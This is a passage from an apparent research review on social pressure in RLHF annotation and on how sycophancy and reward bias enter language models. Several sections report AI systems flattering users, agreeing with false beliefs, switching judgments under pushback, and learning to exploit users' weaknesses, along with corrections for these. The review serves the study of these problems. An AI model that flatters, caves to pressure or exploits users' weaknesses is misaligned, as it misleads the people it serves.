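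A developer could adapt the method to social pressure. Suppose annotators first answer factual questions privately. Weeks later, under normal working conditions, they compare a response that repeats a user's mistake with one that corrects it. If an annotator who knew the right answer chooses the mistaken response, she is probably being polite. The developer could estimate the pressure from these comparisons and subtract it from the comparisons of business plans. This would work only if annotators feel the same pressure in both cases, and people may find it easier to correct a date than to criticise somebody's plan.

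### Fitting a single number

A more modest approach is to estimate only how consistently people choose what they prefer. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* tested this in simulation. Each simulated person had four known rewards to pursue and gave five pieces of feedback on each. The paper then fitted the parameter that multiplies the score difference in the logistic formula. Using the fitted value generally worked better than assuming a standard one, even for some simulated people with systematic biases, but it made no difference for those who were too optimistic about what would happen.

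The same researchers found that overestimating people's consistency does more harm than underestimating it. When a person makes a mistake, the probability that the model assigns to the true reward falls exponentially as the assumed consistency rises, so a model that assumes too much consistency becomes confident in the wrong answer. In a small study with seven real users, fitting the consistency parameter helped with demonstrations, which the researchers had made hard with slippery controls. It made little difference for comparisons, which people already got nearly right.

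This parameter only adjusts the amount of noise, so it can't correct for strong social pressure. Turning a private preference of −0.5 into a report of 0.7 would require a parameter value of −1.4, which describes someone who tends to choose the option they like less.

Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, apply a similar idea to chatbot users who pick between two replies. Some users read carefully and others click at random. If p is the probability that a careful user prefers reply A, and η is a user's attentiveness from 0 to 1, then the user chooses A with probability

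1/2 + η · (p − 1/2).

The same ambiguity appears here. Suppose a user chooses A 60% of the time. She may be fully attentive (η = 1) and mildly prefer A (p = 0.6), or she may be mostly inattentive (η = 0.2) and choose A whenever she pays attention (p = 1). We cannot distinguish these cases from her clicks, however many we collect.

Cai and Li get around this by generating the two replies with two language models, one stronger than the other. They suggest having engineers or language experts label a few tens of examples to estimate how often careful readers prefer the stronger model's reply. A user who prefers it much less often is probably clicking carelessly, and the developer can discard her votes. This is another case of learning about people from questions with known answers. But the method detects only carelessness. If a user always politely picks the more flattering reply, whether the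 method counts her as careless or attentive depends on which model flatters more.

### When the model of the annotator is slightly wrong

No model of people will be exactly right, so it matters how much a small error in the model changes the inferred preference. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) prove one discouraging and one encouraging result about this in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*.

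The discouraging result applies to tasks in which people choose from a continuous range of actions. For any dataset and any assumed model of people, a person could differ from the model by an arbitrarily small amount and still have an inferred reward whose squared error is more than half the largest possible. The proof constructs a person who behaves just as the model predicts, except at the exact actions that appear in the dataset. Hong and colleagues think such a person is unlikely to exist, because their deviations from the model would have to coincide with the data a researcher happened to collect.

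The encouraging result rules out such cases by assuming that the choice probabilities respond smoothly to the reward. The technical condition is strong log-concavity, which means that the logarithm of each choice probability, as a function of the reward, curves downwards at a rate of at least c. Then

average squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) · KL,

where KL measures how far people's real choices are from those the model predicts for people with their true preferences.

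In the business plan example, a developer who ignores the pressure predicts that annotators with their true preferences would choose praise 37.8% of the time, but they actually choose it 66.8% of the time. The KL divergence between these two distributions is about 0.173. Over the relevant range c is about 0.222, so the squared error can be at most 1.56. The actual error is 1.2, or 1.44 when squared, so the bound holds and is fairly tight, but it still allows an error large enough to make the reward model favour praise.

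In this example, an error in the estimated pressure causes an equal error in the reward. If the developer estimates the pressure at 1.0 instead of 1.2, the inferred private preference is −0.3 instead of −0.5, which still favours criticism. If the estimate is 0.6, the inferred preference is +0.1, and the reward model will favour praise. The developer gets the direction right as long as the estimate is above 0.7. When the private preference is closer to even, a smaller error can reverse the inferred direction.

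Hong and colleagues also tested their theory on simulated biases and on ten real people playing Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers trained a model to imitate them, then gradually changed the player model they assumed when inferring the reward, from a near-perfect player towards the imitation. As the assumed model became more realistic, the inferred position of the landing pad became more accurate. Small errors in the model never caused disastrous errors in the inferred reward.

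The model of the annotator may also need terms that nobody has thought of. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) argues that people's preferences depend on how capable they think the AI is. For example, someone comparing two routes for a self-driving car may choose the short one along a cliff if she thinks the car drives perfectly, and the longer inland one if she doesn't. In the paper's human study, changing people's beliefs about the AI's ability significantly changed which behaviour they preferred. A developer who didn't know about these beliefs might mistake their effect for a difference in values, or for social pressure.

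### Changing the pressure on purpose

The most direct way to separate a preference from pressure is to vary the pressure, as in the proposed experiment with named and anonymous annotators. Suppose the named annotators chose praise in 66.8% of comparisons and the anonymous ones in 37.8%. Then

log-odds in public = private preference + pressure = 0.7

log-odds in private = private preference = −0.5

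and subtracting the second line from the first gives a pressure of 1.2. The developer now knows which row of the table is correct.

This calculation assumes that privacy removes all the pressure and that it does not change the preference. Both are normative assumptions in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense. Comparing public and private answers could not rule out the alternative that annotators really like praise and that privacy makes them callous. Still, the assumption that people are more candid when nobody is watching is much more plausible than the assumption that social pressure never affects them.

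Incomplete privacy can lead to the wrong conclusion. Suppose annotators don't fully believe the promise of anonymity and still feel half the pressure. They would then choose praise in 52.5% of the "private" comparisons. The developer would estimate the pressure at 0.6 and the private preference at +0.1, and would still train the model to prefer praise. A promise of anonymity is therefore much less useful than existing procedures that annotators can see protect them.

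The estimate is also an average that can hide differences between people. If half the annotators feel no pressure and the other half feel a pressure of 2.4, the average is 1.2. But together they would choose praise in public 62.4% of the time, and the calculation would give a pressure of only 1.0. The logistic curve flattens near 100%, so extra pressure has little effect on people who already choose praise most of the time. Observing the same annotators in both conditions would help correct this.

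Large effects can be detected with few comparisons. With 100 comparisons in each condition, each from a different person, the 95% margin of error on the pressure of 1.2 is about 0.6, and with 1,000 it is about 0.2. A pressure of 0.16, about the size of the average bias that Blair and colleagues found in surveys on racial prejudice, would take roughly 2,500 comparisons in each condition to detect reliably.

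### Charity collectors at the door

Economists have used the same strategy to find out why people give to charity. Some people give because they want to help or enjoy giving, while others would rather not give but hate refusing in person. *Testing for Altruism and Social Pressure in Charitable Giving* (DellaVigna, List and Malmendier, 2012) separated these motives by giving people a chance to avoid being asked.

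Between April and October 2008, their fundraisers visited 7,668 households in towns around Chicago, collecting for either a well-regarded local children's hospital or a little-known out-of-state charity. According to the trial's registry entry, *The Impact of Social Pressure on Charitable Giving in the United States*, 3,166 households got no warning. Another 3,432 found a flyer on their door the day before, giving the hour of the visit. The remaining 1,070 got a flyer with a box to tick if they didn't want to be disturbed.

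People who want to give should be more likely to be home when they know a collector is coming, whereas people who give only under pressure should avoid the visit. Without a flyer, 41% of households opened the door. The plain flyer reduced this share by 9%, and the flyer with the box reduced it by 23%, counting households that ticked the box as not opening the door. On average, then, people avoided the collector.

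The plain flyer didn't reduce the share of households that gave. The flyer with the box cut it by 28% for the hospital, from a starting level of 7%, and by 40% for the other charity, from 5%. Nearly all of the lost donations were of $10 or less. If people had merely disliked the interruption, some should have given by post or online instead, but only one household out of 7,668 did.

DellaVigna and colleagues then estimated the cost of the pressure in dollars. In their model, a person's satisfaction comes from the money they keep and the pleasure of giving, minus a social cost that is highest for giving nothing and falls to zero once the gift is large enough. Someone who isn't at home avoids this cost. To measure how much effort people will make to be at home, the researchers offered 11,900 other households $0, $5 or $10 to complete a survey.

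"Testing for Altruism and Social Pressure in Charitable Giving" estimates that saying no felt as bad as losing $3.75 when the collector came for the hospital and $1.44 when the collector came for the other charity, though the second figure is only marginally significant. About half of the donors would have preferred that the collector had never come. On average, a visit left a household worse off by $1.10 for the hospital and $0.44 for the other charity.

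This experiment also shows why a simple subtraction can mislead. The full model implies that the hospital's collectors exerted more pressure than the other charity's. Subtraction suggests they exerted less, because the flyer with the box reduced the log-odds of giving by about 0.35 for the hospital and 0.53 for the other charity. A likely reason is that the flyer also encouraged people who liked the hospital to be at home, which hid part of the drop in giving, although with so few donors the difference between the two drops could also be chance.

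The results have other possible explanations. A flyer might make a charity look less respectable, but that should have reduced large gifts as well as small ones. People may also give to prove to themselves that they are generous, and find it easier to avoid a collector than to refuse one. DellaVigna and colleagues think this explanation fits less well, because 12% of the households that could tick the box did so, and ticking it is a fairly open way of refusing.

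Annotation companies could copy the design by telling annotators in advance that a supervisor will watch the next batch and offering them a different batch at the same pay. If the annotators who usually choose praise under supervision are the ones who opt out, that would suggest they felt pressured. Companies would have to keep track of who opted out, because those who stayed would no longer be typical.

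### Ratings and clicks

On websites, the simplest way to vary social influence is to ask people for their opinion before and after they see what others think. Researchers did this on the California Report Card, a rating site meant to encourage political engagement. Users gave a rating, saw the average, and could then rate again. In 9,390 ratings, the researchers found statistically significant evidence that people moved towards the average. They then fitted a curve to predict what someone's rating would have been without the influence, so that they could correct ratings given only after the person had seen the average.

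Comparing the same person's two answers avoids the problem of differences between people. But the change between the answers reflects informational as well as normative conformity, and only normative conformity is a response to pressure. People might also change their minds because they have thought about the question for longer. A control group that rates twice without seeing the average would reveal this.

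Most companies have only ordinary records of what people clicked. *Disentangling User Interest and Conformity for Recommendation with Causal Embedding* (Zheng, Gao and colleagues, 2020) tries to extract the private preference from such records. Its model gives each user and product a score for interest and another for conformity, and adds the two to predict clicks. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that infinitely many pairs of scores give the same sum, as with the 0.7 in the business plan example.

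One model uses popularity to separate interest from conformity. Suppose a user clicks on an obscure bicycle and ignores a bestselling one. Conformity would have favoured the bestseller, so the click must reflect interest in the obscure bicycle. If the user instead clicks on the bestseller, the reason could be interest, conformity or both. The model therefore learns interest mainly from choices that go against the crowd. Similarly, an annotator who openly chooses criticism when everyone else likes the praise gives strong evidence of what she thinks.

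Zheng and colleagues report improvements of more than 15% over the best earlier methods on standard measures of recommendation quality, using two large datasets. They chose test data in which popular products made up a different share of the clicks than in training, so a model that had only learned to recommend bestsellers would do poorly.

This is good evidence that separating the scores helps to predict clicks. It is weaker evidence that the "interest" score measures what people privately want, because nobody asked them. The method assumes that popularity affects clicks through conformity and not through quality. But a bicycle may sell well because it is good, in which case some of the "conformity" score reflects sound judgment. *Disentangled Causal Embedding With Contrastive Learning For Recommender System* (2023) presents a later model of the same kind and lists quality among the possible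 causes of a click, but its model also includes only interest and conformity.

The recommendations also influence clicks, since people can only click on what they see. *Deconvolving Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Sinha, Gleich and Ramani, 2017) sets out assumptions under which an analyst can remove a recommender's influence from the ratings it has collected. Preference data from a chatbot's users could have a similar problem if people get used to a flattering style and start to prefer it.

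### Norms that people have absorbed

Comparing public and private answers works best when the pressure comes entirely from other people. Suppose colleagues account for only 0.7 of the total pressure of 1.2 to choose praise, and the other 0.5 comes from guilt, because the annotators grew up believing that criticism is unkind. In private, the guilt would exactly cancel their dislike of the bad plan, so they would choose praise half the time. The developer would estimate the pressure at 0.7 and the private preference at zero.

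That estimate is correct if guilt counts as part of a private preference. A developer who thinks guilt distorts people's real views will need another way to remove it, and whether to remove it depends on which preference the system should learn.

Absorbed norms also weaken the assumption that private answers reveal a preference free of social pressure. An annotator who chooses praise for months to please a supervisor may come to believe that people need encouragement. She would then give the same answers in public and in private, and the model would estimate zero pressure even though pressure produced her preference. Researchers could test for this by randomly assigning new annotators to a month of supervised or private work, then having everyone answer privately. If the supervised group still chose praise more often than the private group, the pressure would have changed their preferences,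 or at least their habits.

Privacy may also make people careless. If carelessness flipped 20% of the private choices in the business plan example, the estimated pressure would fall from 1.2 to 1.0. Including a few comparisons with obvious answers in both conditions would show whether annotators were paying less attention in private.

### Could a system exploit what it learns?

Some researchers think it is dangerous for an AI to model human weaknesses well. An AI that knows a user gives in to social pressure can apply that pressure, for instance by mentioning that most people agree with the AI. Gorman and Armstrong (2022), in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, conclude that knowing people's irrationalities makes an AI more dangerous than knowing their values does, and that AI should learn values directly instead of learning biases and deducing values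 from behaviour.

They illustrate this with a simulated video recommender. Each day it picks one of 1,000 videos for a user. Each video has five features that relate to what the user enjoys and five that are tricks, such as cliffhangers, to which the user is more or less susceptible. The more closely a video matches the user on all ten features, the more likely the user is to finish it. But the user benefits only from the features they enjoy, and watching a poor match is worse than doing something else.

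A recommender that knew everything about its users and tried to maximise viewing got them to finish 77% of the videos but left them worse off, with an average reward of about −2.4. A recommender that chose the video each user would most enjoy got them to finish only 46%, and their average reward was about +3. Among the recommenders that tried to maximise viewing, the one that started out knowing only users' preferences did the least harm, but it became more harmful as it learned their weaknesses.

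Armstrong and Mindermann raise a related worry about systems that do try to give people what they want. If people are irrational, such a system may serve them better, by their own standards, if it overrides their choices. It might also push people into wanting something that is easier to provide. Their model can describe this as harm to the original preference, but it does not represent a person's right to make their own decisions.

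The simulation suggests a reply, though, because its best and worst results differ mainly in the recommender's objective. The recommender that served people well would have done no harm if it had also had a model of their weaknesses, since its objective gave it no reason to exploit them. A recommender that started with no information about the user, but was designed to maximise viewing, gradually learned from what people watched and came to behave like the one that had full information. Leaving out a model of human weaknesses therefore doesn't prevent exploitation. The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in 2025 became more flattering after training that included users' votes, although nobody had given it a model of how flattery works.

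A developer can also keep the estimate of social pressure away from the deployed model. The developer needs the estimate only to correct the reward that the language model trains on, and can calculate it from averages over many annotators without profiling any user. This leaves less to exploit than there would be in a system that tracks how each user responds to pressure during a conversation.

The objection is more serious for a product that builds such profiles and earns money from engagement. Gorman and Armstrong point out that it also applies during development, because developers will probably refine their normative assumptions by trial and error. Until those assumptions are right, a capable system could hold a lot of information about how to influence people while still optimizing for the wrong goal.

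## Correcting the learned reward or replacing the human judge

Developers can't always collect the new comparisons they need to deliberately vary the pressure. The annotators may have left, or the data may consist of old votes from a public website. Developers can still correct the reward they learned from the old comparisons, change how much each comparison counts, or have an AI system judge the same responses again.

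### A penalty for agreement

Shapira and colleagues propose a correction that leaves the annotators' bias in the data but stops training from magnifying it. They look for a model that agrees with a user's false belief no more often than the starting model did, and that is otherwise as close as possible, in KL divergence, to the model that ordinary RLHF would have produced.

The limit applies only to the total share of responses that agree. Changing which agreeing responses the model favours, or which corrections, would move it further from the ordinary result without helping to meet the limit. The best solution therefore leaves those proportions alone and scales down the probability of every agreeing response by the same factor. Since training multiplies each response's probability by e^(k·r), this amounts to subtracting a constant λ from the reward of every agreeing response:

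corrected reward = r − λ · g,

where g is again 1 for agreement and 0 for correction.

To find λ, let p again be the share of responses that agreed before training, and let m₁ and m₀ be the averages of e^(k·r) over agreeing and correcting responses. With the penalty, the share that agree after training is

p · m₁ · e^(−kλ) / [p · m₁ · e^(−kλ) + (1 − p) · m₀].

This equals p when m₁ · e^(−kλ) = m₀. If training wouldn't have increased agreement anyway, no penalty is needed, so

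λ = max{0, (1/k) · log(m₁/m₀)}.

In the business plan example, praise scores 0.7 and criticism scores 0, so m₁ is e^(0.7k), m₀ is 1, and the penalty is 0.7 at any strength of training.

| Penalty on praise | Score of praise minus score of criticism | Praise after training, k = 1 | Praise after training, k = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | +0.7 | 46.3% | 77.8% |
| 0.7 | 0 | 30% | 30% |
| 1.2 | −0.5 | 20.6% | 8.7% |

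The penalty of 0.7 returns praise to 30%, the rate before training, by making praise and criticism score the same, although the annotators privately prefer criticism. Recovering that preference would take a penalty of 1.2, the full social pressure, but a developer who has only the annotators' reports doesn't know that number. The method therefore aims only to keep training from amplifying praise.

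The starting rate is also a questionable standard. A model that praised bad plans 60% of the time before RLHF could keep doing so. It may well have learned this behavior from examples written by people who felt the same pressure as the annotators.

When scores vary within each group, the penalty depends on how hard the developer trains. In the earlier case, every agreeing response scores 1, a tenth of corrections score 3 and the rest score 0. The formula then gives a penalty of 0.40 at k = 0.5 and no penalty at k = 2, because stronger training already favors the corrections that score 3.

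Calculating a separate penalty for every prompt would take a lot of work, and the results might not carry over to new prompts. Shapira and colleagues therefore also derive a single penalty that keeps the average rate of agreement across all prompts with false beliefs at its starting level. Agreement can still rise on some of those prompts. Suppose a model starts by agreeing 30% of the time on two prompts, and the reward favours agreement by 0.7 on one and correction by 0.3 on the other. At k = 1, a shared penalty of about 0.25 keeps the average at 30%, but the model agrees about 40% of the time on the first prompt and 20% on the second.

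### Detecting agreement

Shapira and colleagues describe their treatment of the penalty as theoretical. Papadatos and Freedman had already tested a similar idea in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy* (2024). They trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to recognise sycophantic responses from the reward model's internal activations. They then subtracted the probe's score from the reward, scaling the score so that it varied about three-quarters as much as the reward.

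For the test, a language model gave feedback on 300 poems. It saw each poem three times, once with no opinion from the user, once with the user saying they really liked it, and once with the user saying they really disliked it. GPT-4 judged whether the user's opinion had made the feedback more positive. A model that ignored the user's opinion would be equally likely to give more positive feedback whether the user liked or disliked the poem, so the researchers measured sycophancy as the gap between those two rates. When they used the original reward to pick the best of up to 32 responses, the gap grew as they sampled more responses, but it shrank when they used the corrected reward.

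This evidence is encouraging but limited. Papadatos and Freedman selected among responses and didn't train a model by reinforcement learning, which would give the model more scope to find responses that the probe scores wrongly. A poem also has no correct assessment, so the test measures whether feedback follows the user's mood, not whether the model endorses false claims. They warn that probes can be brittle, and they leave for later work how much the penalty harms other aspects of quality.

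The penalty in Shapira and colleagues' theory requires judging whether the user's belief is false and whether the response agrees with it. Wrongly judging a belief false would penalise the model for agreeing with a user who is right. Agreement is hard to judge because people often imply a view without stating it, and a response can endorse a view by leaving things out. Shapira and colleagues suggest using a language model, a small trained classifier or a probe as the detector, but warn that a model trained against any of these may exploit the detector's errors.

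Suppose a detector catches 80% of the praise for the bad business plan and misses the subtlest 20%, which makes up 6% of all responses before training. With a penalty of 0.7 on the praise that the detector catches, training at k = 3 raises the missed praise to 34% of responses and total praise to 51%. Even if a harsher penalty eliminated all detectable praise, the model would still praise the plan 41% of the time, because the reward would still favour the praise that the detector misses.

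Detectors may also fail on unfamiliar topics. Papadatos and Freedman's probe worked well on a set of political questions it hadn't seen in training. But they describe an earlier attempt by other researchers to train sycophancy out of models directly, using synthetic examples. That training reduced sycophancy by 20% on average on survey questions about language research, the kind used in the training, but not on questions about politics or philosophy.

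### Rebalancing the comparisons

A developer can change the preference data instead of the reward learned from it. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest checking the data according to whether the user's claim is valid, then reweighting it before training so that the preference for agreement isn't concentrated in cases where the user needs correcting. They didn't train a model on reweighted data, so the effect is unknown.

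Suppose a reward model recognises agreement but can't tell whether the user is right. In 90% of comparisons the user's claim is valid, and annotators prefer agreement 80% of the time. In the other 10% the claim is invalid, and they prefer agreement 30% of the time. Overall, annotators choose agreement 75% of the time, so the reward model scores it 1.1 higher than disagreement, whether or not the claim is valid. If the developer gives valid and invalid claims equal total weight, the weighted rate falls to 55% and the difference in scores to 0.2.

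This works because the annotators in the example mostly want invalid claims corrected. Chatbot Arena's voters favoured agreement even with invalid moral claims, so giving more weight to their comparisons on such claims would train the model to flatter more. A developer would do better to leave those comparisons out or replace them with ones from Community Alignment, where annotators showed no clear preference for agreement on such claims.

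Rebalancing also can't correct a bias that runs through a whole category. If annotators choose praise in 66.8% of comparisons of flawed business plans, doubling the weight of all those comparisons leaves the figure at 66.8%. If the developer instead counted each comparison in which criticism won 3.3 times, and the rest once, the share for praise would fall to 37.8%, the private figure. But 3.3 is e^1.2, where 1.2 is the strength of the pressure, so the developer would have to know that strength to choose the weight, just as they would to choose the right penalty.

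Someone also has to decide which claims are invalid. Bhattacharjee and colleagues' grader has seven categories, including "contested", "unverifiable" and one for religious or value-based claims, so it doesn't have to label every moral view true or false. A developer who reweights the data still has to decide how much agreement each category deserves, which is partly a judgment about values.

### Fixing one bias can feed another

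A correction can remove the bias it targets and still make the model worse. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) is named for cases in which removing one bias from a reward shifts the pressure of training towards another. Rewards pick up many superficial features that partly track quality, such as length and confidence, and these features tend to occur together. A model that can no longer earn reward through one of them may start to rely on another.

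Lamparth and colleagues demonstrated this with a length penalty. They trained a small Llama model with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that compares several responses to the same prompt, and subtracted points for every extra word fragment. They repeated the training four times at each of three penalty levels, including zero.

| Measure | No penalty | Largest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length, in tokens | 204 | 170 |
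| Average confidence the model expressed | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Chance of expressing more confidence in a right answer than in a wrong one | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA, a test of open-ended factual questions | 0.56 | 0.41 |

The penalty shortened the answers, but the model also became more confident and much less accurate, and its confidence became a poorer guide to whether it was right. Training without the penalty changed neither confidence nor accuracy, so the penalty caused the damage. A developer could easily have missed the damage, because accuracy on MMLU, a popular multiple-choice test, didn't change. Lamparth and colleagues think a length penalty discourages models from hedging, which would explain the extra confidence.

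They did not test an agreement penalty, and their length penalty had no statistically significant effect on how often the model gave in to users. But they did find a link between agreement and length in 14,375 responses from eight models to Reddit posts about personal conflicts, all by posters whom other users had judged to be in the wrong. After they controlled for the model and the prompt, responses that took the poster's side were about 125 characters shorter than the others.

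Even a perfect agreement penalty would change any trait that correlates with agreement. If praise for business plans were shorter than criticism by the same amount, cutting praise from 77.8% to 30% would lengthen the average response by about 60 characters. That would do little harm, but the penalty would also increase any habit that is more common in critical responses, such as harshness or nitpicking.

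Lamparth and colleagues also prove that developers can't rule out such problems with the usual method of testing a corrected reward model on a fixed set of responses. A successful correction, a substitution and an overcorrection can all produce the same results on that set, even if the tester knows the true quality of every response. The proof keeps the reward, the correction and the test set the same and changes only the language model trained on the reward, showing that the same corrected reward can improve one model and harm another.

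They show how this can happen in practice by retesting a published method that removes the link between reward and length. Across five reward models, the method cut the average size of the correlation from 0.316 to 0.037 when they pooled responses to different prompts. But a reward model has to choose between responses to the same prompt, and in those comparisons four of the five corrected models favoured shorter answers. When the researchers used one of the corrected models to pick answers to school maths problems, accuracy fell by 3.6 points.

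Their remedy is to train a model or select responses with the corrected reward, then check true quality along with features that the correction didn't target. They recommend tracking at least length, confidence and sycophancy, and repeating the test with at least two unrelated starting models. The test can rule out a new bias only in the features it measures. None of the 30 published corrections they surveyed had enough evidence to show that it removed a bias without creating another. Twelve did improve the trained model's measured quality, but their developers didn't report what happened to the other features.

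### Judging again with AI

A developer who can't call back the annotators could avoid the biased human data entirely by having a language model compare every pair of old responses again. The model doesn't face pressure from colleagues or an employer, and the developer can give it written rules and a list of facts to check. Shapira and colleagues see their results as support for this approach, because they trace sycophancy to the preferences in the data and not to a flaw in how reward models learn from them.

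But language models learn from human writing and often from human preferences, so they may share the annotators' habits. The general-purpose models that Bharadwaj and colleagues used as judges favoured agreeable responses far more than people did.

Wu tested how firmly AI judges hold to their choices. He adapted experiments on choice blindness, in which people often fail to notice that someone has swapped the option they picked for another. Fifteen language models from eight providers each compared 200 pairs of responses from HH-RLHF and explained their choices. Wu then replied in one of three ways. In the first, he calmly referred to the rejected response as the model's choice. In the second, he correctly named the model's choice but said that the other response was much better and that the model should reconsider. In the control, he correctly named the model's choice and applied no pressure.

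Nine of the models almost never went along with the calm mistake, accepting it at most 1.5% of the time. The other six accepted it between 4.1% and 33.0% of the time. Pressure had a far larger effect. Among the thirteen models that Wu tested correctly, the median model switched to the other response 91.4% of the time. (He left two out of this comparison because a coding error had combined the pressure with the mistake.)

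Some models seem to have noticed the mistake only by rereading their explanations. When Wu had the models first give a choice without an explanation, four of the fifteen became significantly more likely to accept the wrong attribution. DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. Six models still caught nearly every mistake.

The 91.4% probably makes AI judges look worse than they are. People often disagree about pairs in this dataset, and participants in another of Wu's experiments matched its labels only 56.1% of the time, so a judge may have had little reason to insist on its first choice for many pairs. Developers also don't normally argue with an AI judge. They show it each pair once and record the answer. The models Wu tested are also older than the leading models of late 2026.

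The result matters more where opinions reach the judge before it decides. For example, a user's message may call a business plan brilliant, or a developer may have several judges discuss their verdicts. Wu's test doesn't measure either case, but developers could easily check the first by having the judge compare the same two responses with and without the user's opinion in the prompt, and seeing whether its choice changes. The first comparison wouldn't influence the second, as it might with a human annotator who remembered it.

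Adding more judges helps only if their biases differ. *Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) compared the scores of seven open reward models with the answers that different groups of Americans gave in opinion surveys. The models differed in how well they matched people overall, but they tended to match the same groups best and worst, with an average rank correlation of 0.67. Prompting the models to take a particular group's point of view didn't remove these biases.

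### Rubrics that reward agreement

Developers often give AI judges a rubric, a written list of what to reward. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested whether well-meaning rubrics could make a model more sycophantic. They started with a list of 3,602 values that AI systems express in real conversations and picked 20, including empathy, supportiveness and social harmony, that seemed especially likely to lead a judge to favour sycophancy. For each value, they had a language model write one rubric that stressed it and another that stressed its opposite.

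The instructions for writing the rubrics didn't mention sycophancy, but some of the rubrics rewarded it. The social harmony rubric favored responses that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

The researchers trained a separate copy of a small Llama model with each of the 40 rubrics and measured how often it agreed with users when it shouldn't have. Models trained on the rubrics that stressed the values did so 39.88% of the time on average, compared with 36.93% for models trained on the opposite rubrics. The gap was in the same direction for all 20 values, and largest for supportiveness, at 5.98 points. The average gap grew throughout training, from 0.34 points after 10 steps to 1.66 after 500 and 2.95 after 1,000, when the experiment ended.

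A neutral rubric produced inappropriate agreement 37.89% of the time, so stressing the values added only about 2 points, and most of the inappropriate agreement must have come from something else. The researchers had also chosen values that were likely to cause problems. When they picked 20 values at random, stressing a value sometimes raised inappropriate agreement and sometimes lowered it. The experiment shows that a rubric can cause inappropriate agreement, but not how often companies' rubrics do.

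Rubrics have one clear advantage over human annotators because anyone can read them. An annotator who feels she ought to be supportive leaves no record of that feeling, but a developer who finds the line in a rubric about avoiding contentious corrections can delete it and train again.

### Models that give socially desirable answers

An AI judge might also favour socially approved answers even without a rubric that requires them. The evidence so far comes mostly from personality questionnaires. Salecha, Ireland and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses*, gave language models a standard set of 100 questions about traits such as agreeableness and neuroticism. When GPT-4 received 20 questions at a time instead of one, its answers moved towards the more desirable end of each trait by an average of 1.20 standard deviations of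 human scores.

The likely reason is that a group of questions reveals the purpose of the test. GPT-4 could tell from five random questions that they came from a personality survey more than 90% of the time. Telling it outright that it was taking one had about as large an effect as showing it five questions at once. Rewording the questions as negatives roughly halved the bias, so a general tendency to agree with statements may explain some of it, but not all.

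These models are now several generations old, and later tests have used different ones. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues, 2024) tested 20 models for 30 biases, including social desirability, and found each bias in at least some models.

*Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs* (Okada, Furukawa and Bunji, 2026) asked nine models to answer as 50 invented people with known personalities, once honestly and once to make the best possible impression. When the models rated one statement at a time, their answers changed a lot between the two instructions. The answers changed much less when the models chose which of two equally desirable statements fitted the person better, and they still largely matched the intended personalities.

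Okada and colleagues measured how much models can change their answers when asked to look good, which isn't evidence that they do so unprompted. Their solution could still be useful for AI judges. If a developer rewrote the two responses to be equally warm before the judge saw them, the judge couldn't choose one just because it sounded nicer. This may not work as well as it did for personality statements, because warmth can be hard to separate from content in a real response. A model's description of its own personality may also be a poor predictor of which business advice it would choose.

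The studies don't establish that RLHF taught the models to give these answers. Malberg and colleagues say only that human biases are likely to enter models through training. Okada and colleagues find the bias unsurprising because developers train models to be helpful and inoffensive, but they don't test the connection. Salecha and colleagues leave the role of preference training to future research. They found more bias in larger and more recent models, but those models differ from earlier ones in many ways besides their preference training.

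Ordinary text is another plausible source of the bias. People describe themselves favourably in surveys, job applications and dating profiles, and a model that learned to predict such text might do the same even before preference training. Researchers could test this by giving a model the same questionnaire before and after that training. If the bias appeared only afterwards, they could train two more copies, one on preference comparisons from annotators whose supervisor saw their names and one on comparisons from anonymous annotators. A larger bias in the first copy would be evidence that social pressure on the annotators had contributed to the model's bias.

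## Asking questions so that no single answer can be exposed

According to Blair and colleagues' theory, people distort an answer for an audience only if they believe the audience can work out what they said. A developer could therefore try to prevent social pressure, instead of correcting for it later, by making individual answers hard to trace.

### Answering without an interviewer

One step is to let people answer without an interviewer. *More is not always better* (Höglinger and Jann, 2018) cites a study that checked university graduates' reported grades against the university's records. Graduates hid poor grades most often when a person interviewed them by phone. They did so less often when they used an automated phone system or a web form, but still at a high rate.

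Annotators already work alone at a screen, so letting them answer in private adds little protection. The company's records are a greater risk, because they may link each choice to an account so that the company can pay people and check their work. A company can delete those links, but then it can't trace careless work, and annotators can't verify that the links are gone. Removing names also gives a small team little protection. If all five members chose criticism, a supervisor who sees the totals knows what each of them chose.

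### Randomised response

In 1965 Stanley Warner proposed randomised response, a method that gives people some protection even when their names stay attached to their answers. Suppose an annotator uses a spinner that nobody else can see. If it lands in a marked area covering three quarters of the dial, she reports the response she prefers. Otherwise, she reports the other one. If she reports a preference for criticism, her supervisor can't tell whether that is her real preference or the result of the spin.

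The developer knows the odds on the spinner, and so can undo its effect on the average. If a share p of annotators privately prefers the praise, the share that reports praise is

0.75p + 0.25(1 − p) = 0.25 + 0.5p.

In the business plan example, p is 37.8%. If the spinner removes all the social pressure, about 43.9% of reports will favour praise. The developer sees only the 43.9% and calculates

p = (0.439 − 0.25) / 0.5 = 0.378.

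This protection makes the estimate less precise. With 1,000 direct and honest answers, the estimate would have a standard error of 1.5 percentage points. With the spinner, the reported share has a standard error of about 1.6 points, and dividing by 0.5 doubles that to 3.1. The error shrinks with the square root of the number of answers, so the developer needs about four times as many for the same precision.

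Later versions change what people do when they don't answer the sensitive question. In the forced-response version, the device randomly assigns some people to say "yes" or "no" whatever the truth is. In the unrelated-question version, they answer a harmless question instead. The crosswise version needs no device. The annotator considers two questions, such as whether she prefers the praise and whether her mother was born between January and March, and says only whether her two answers are the same or different. About a quarter of mothers have birthdays in those months, so the precision is the same as with the spinner. But if an annotator used the birthday question for hundreds of comparisons, anyone who learned her mother's birthday could decode all of them.

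### List experiments

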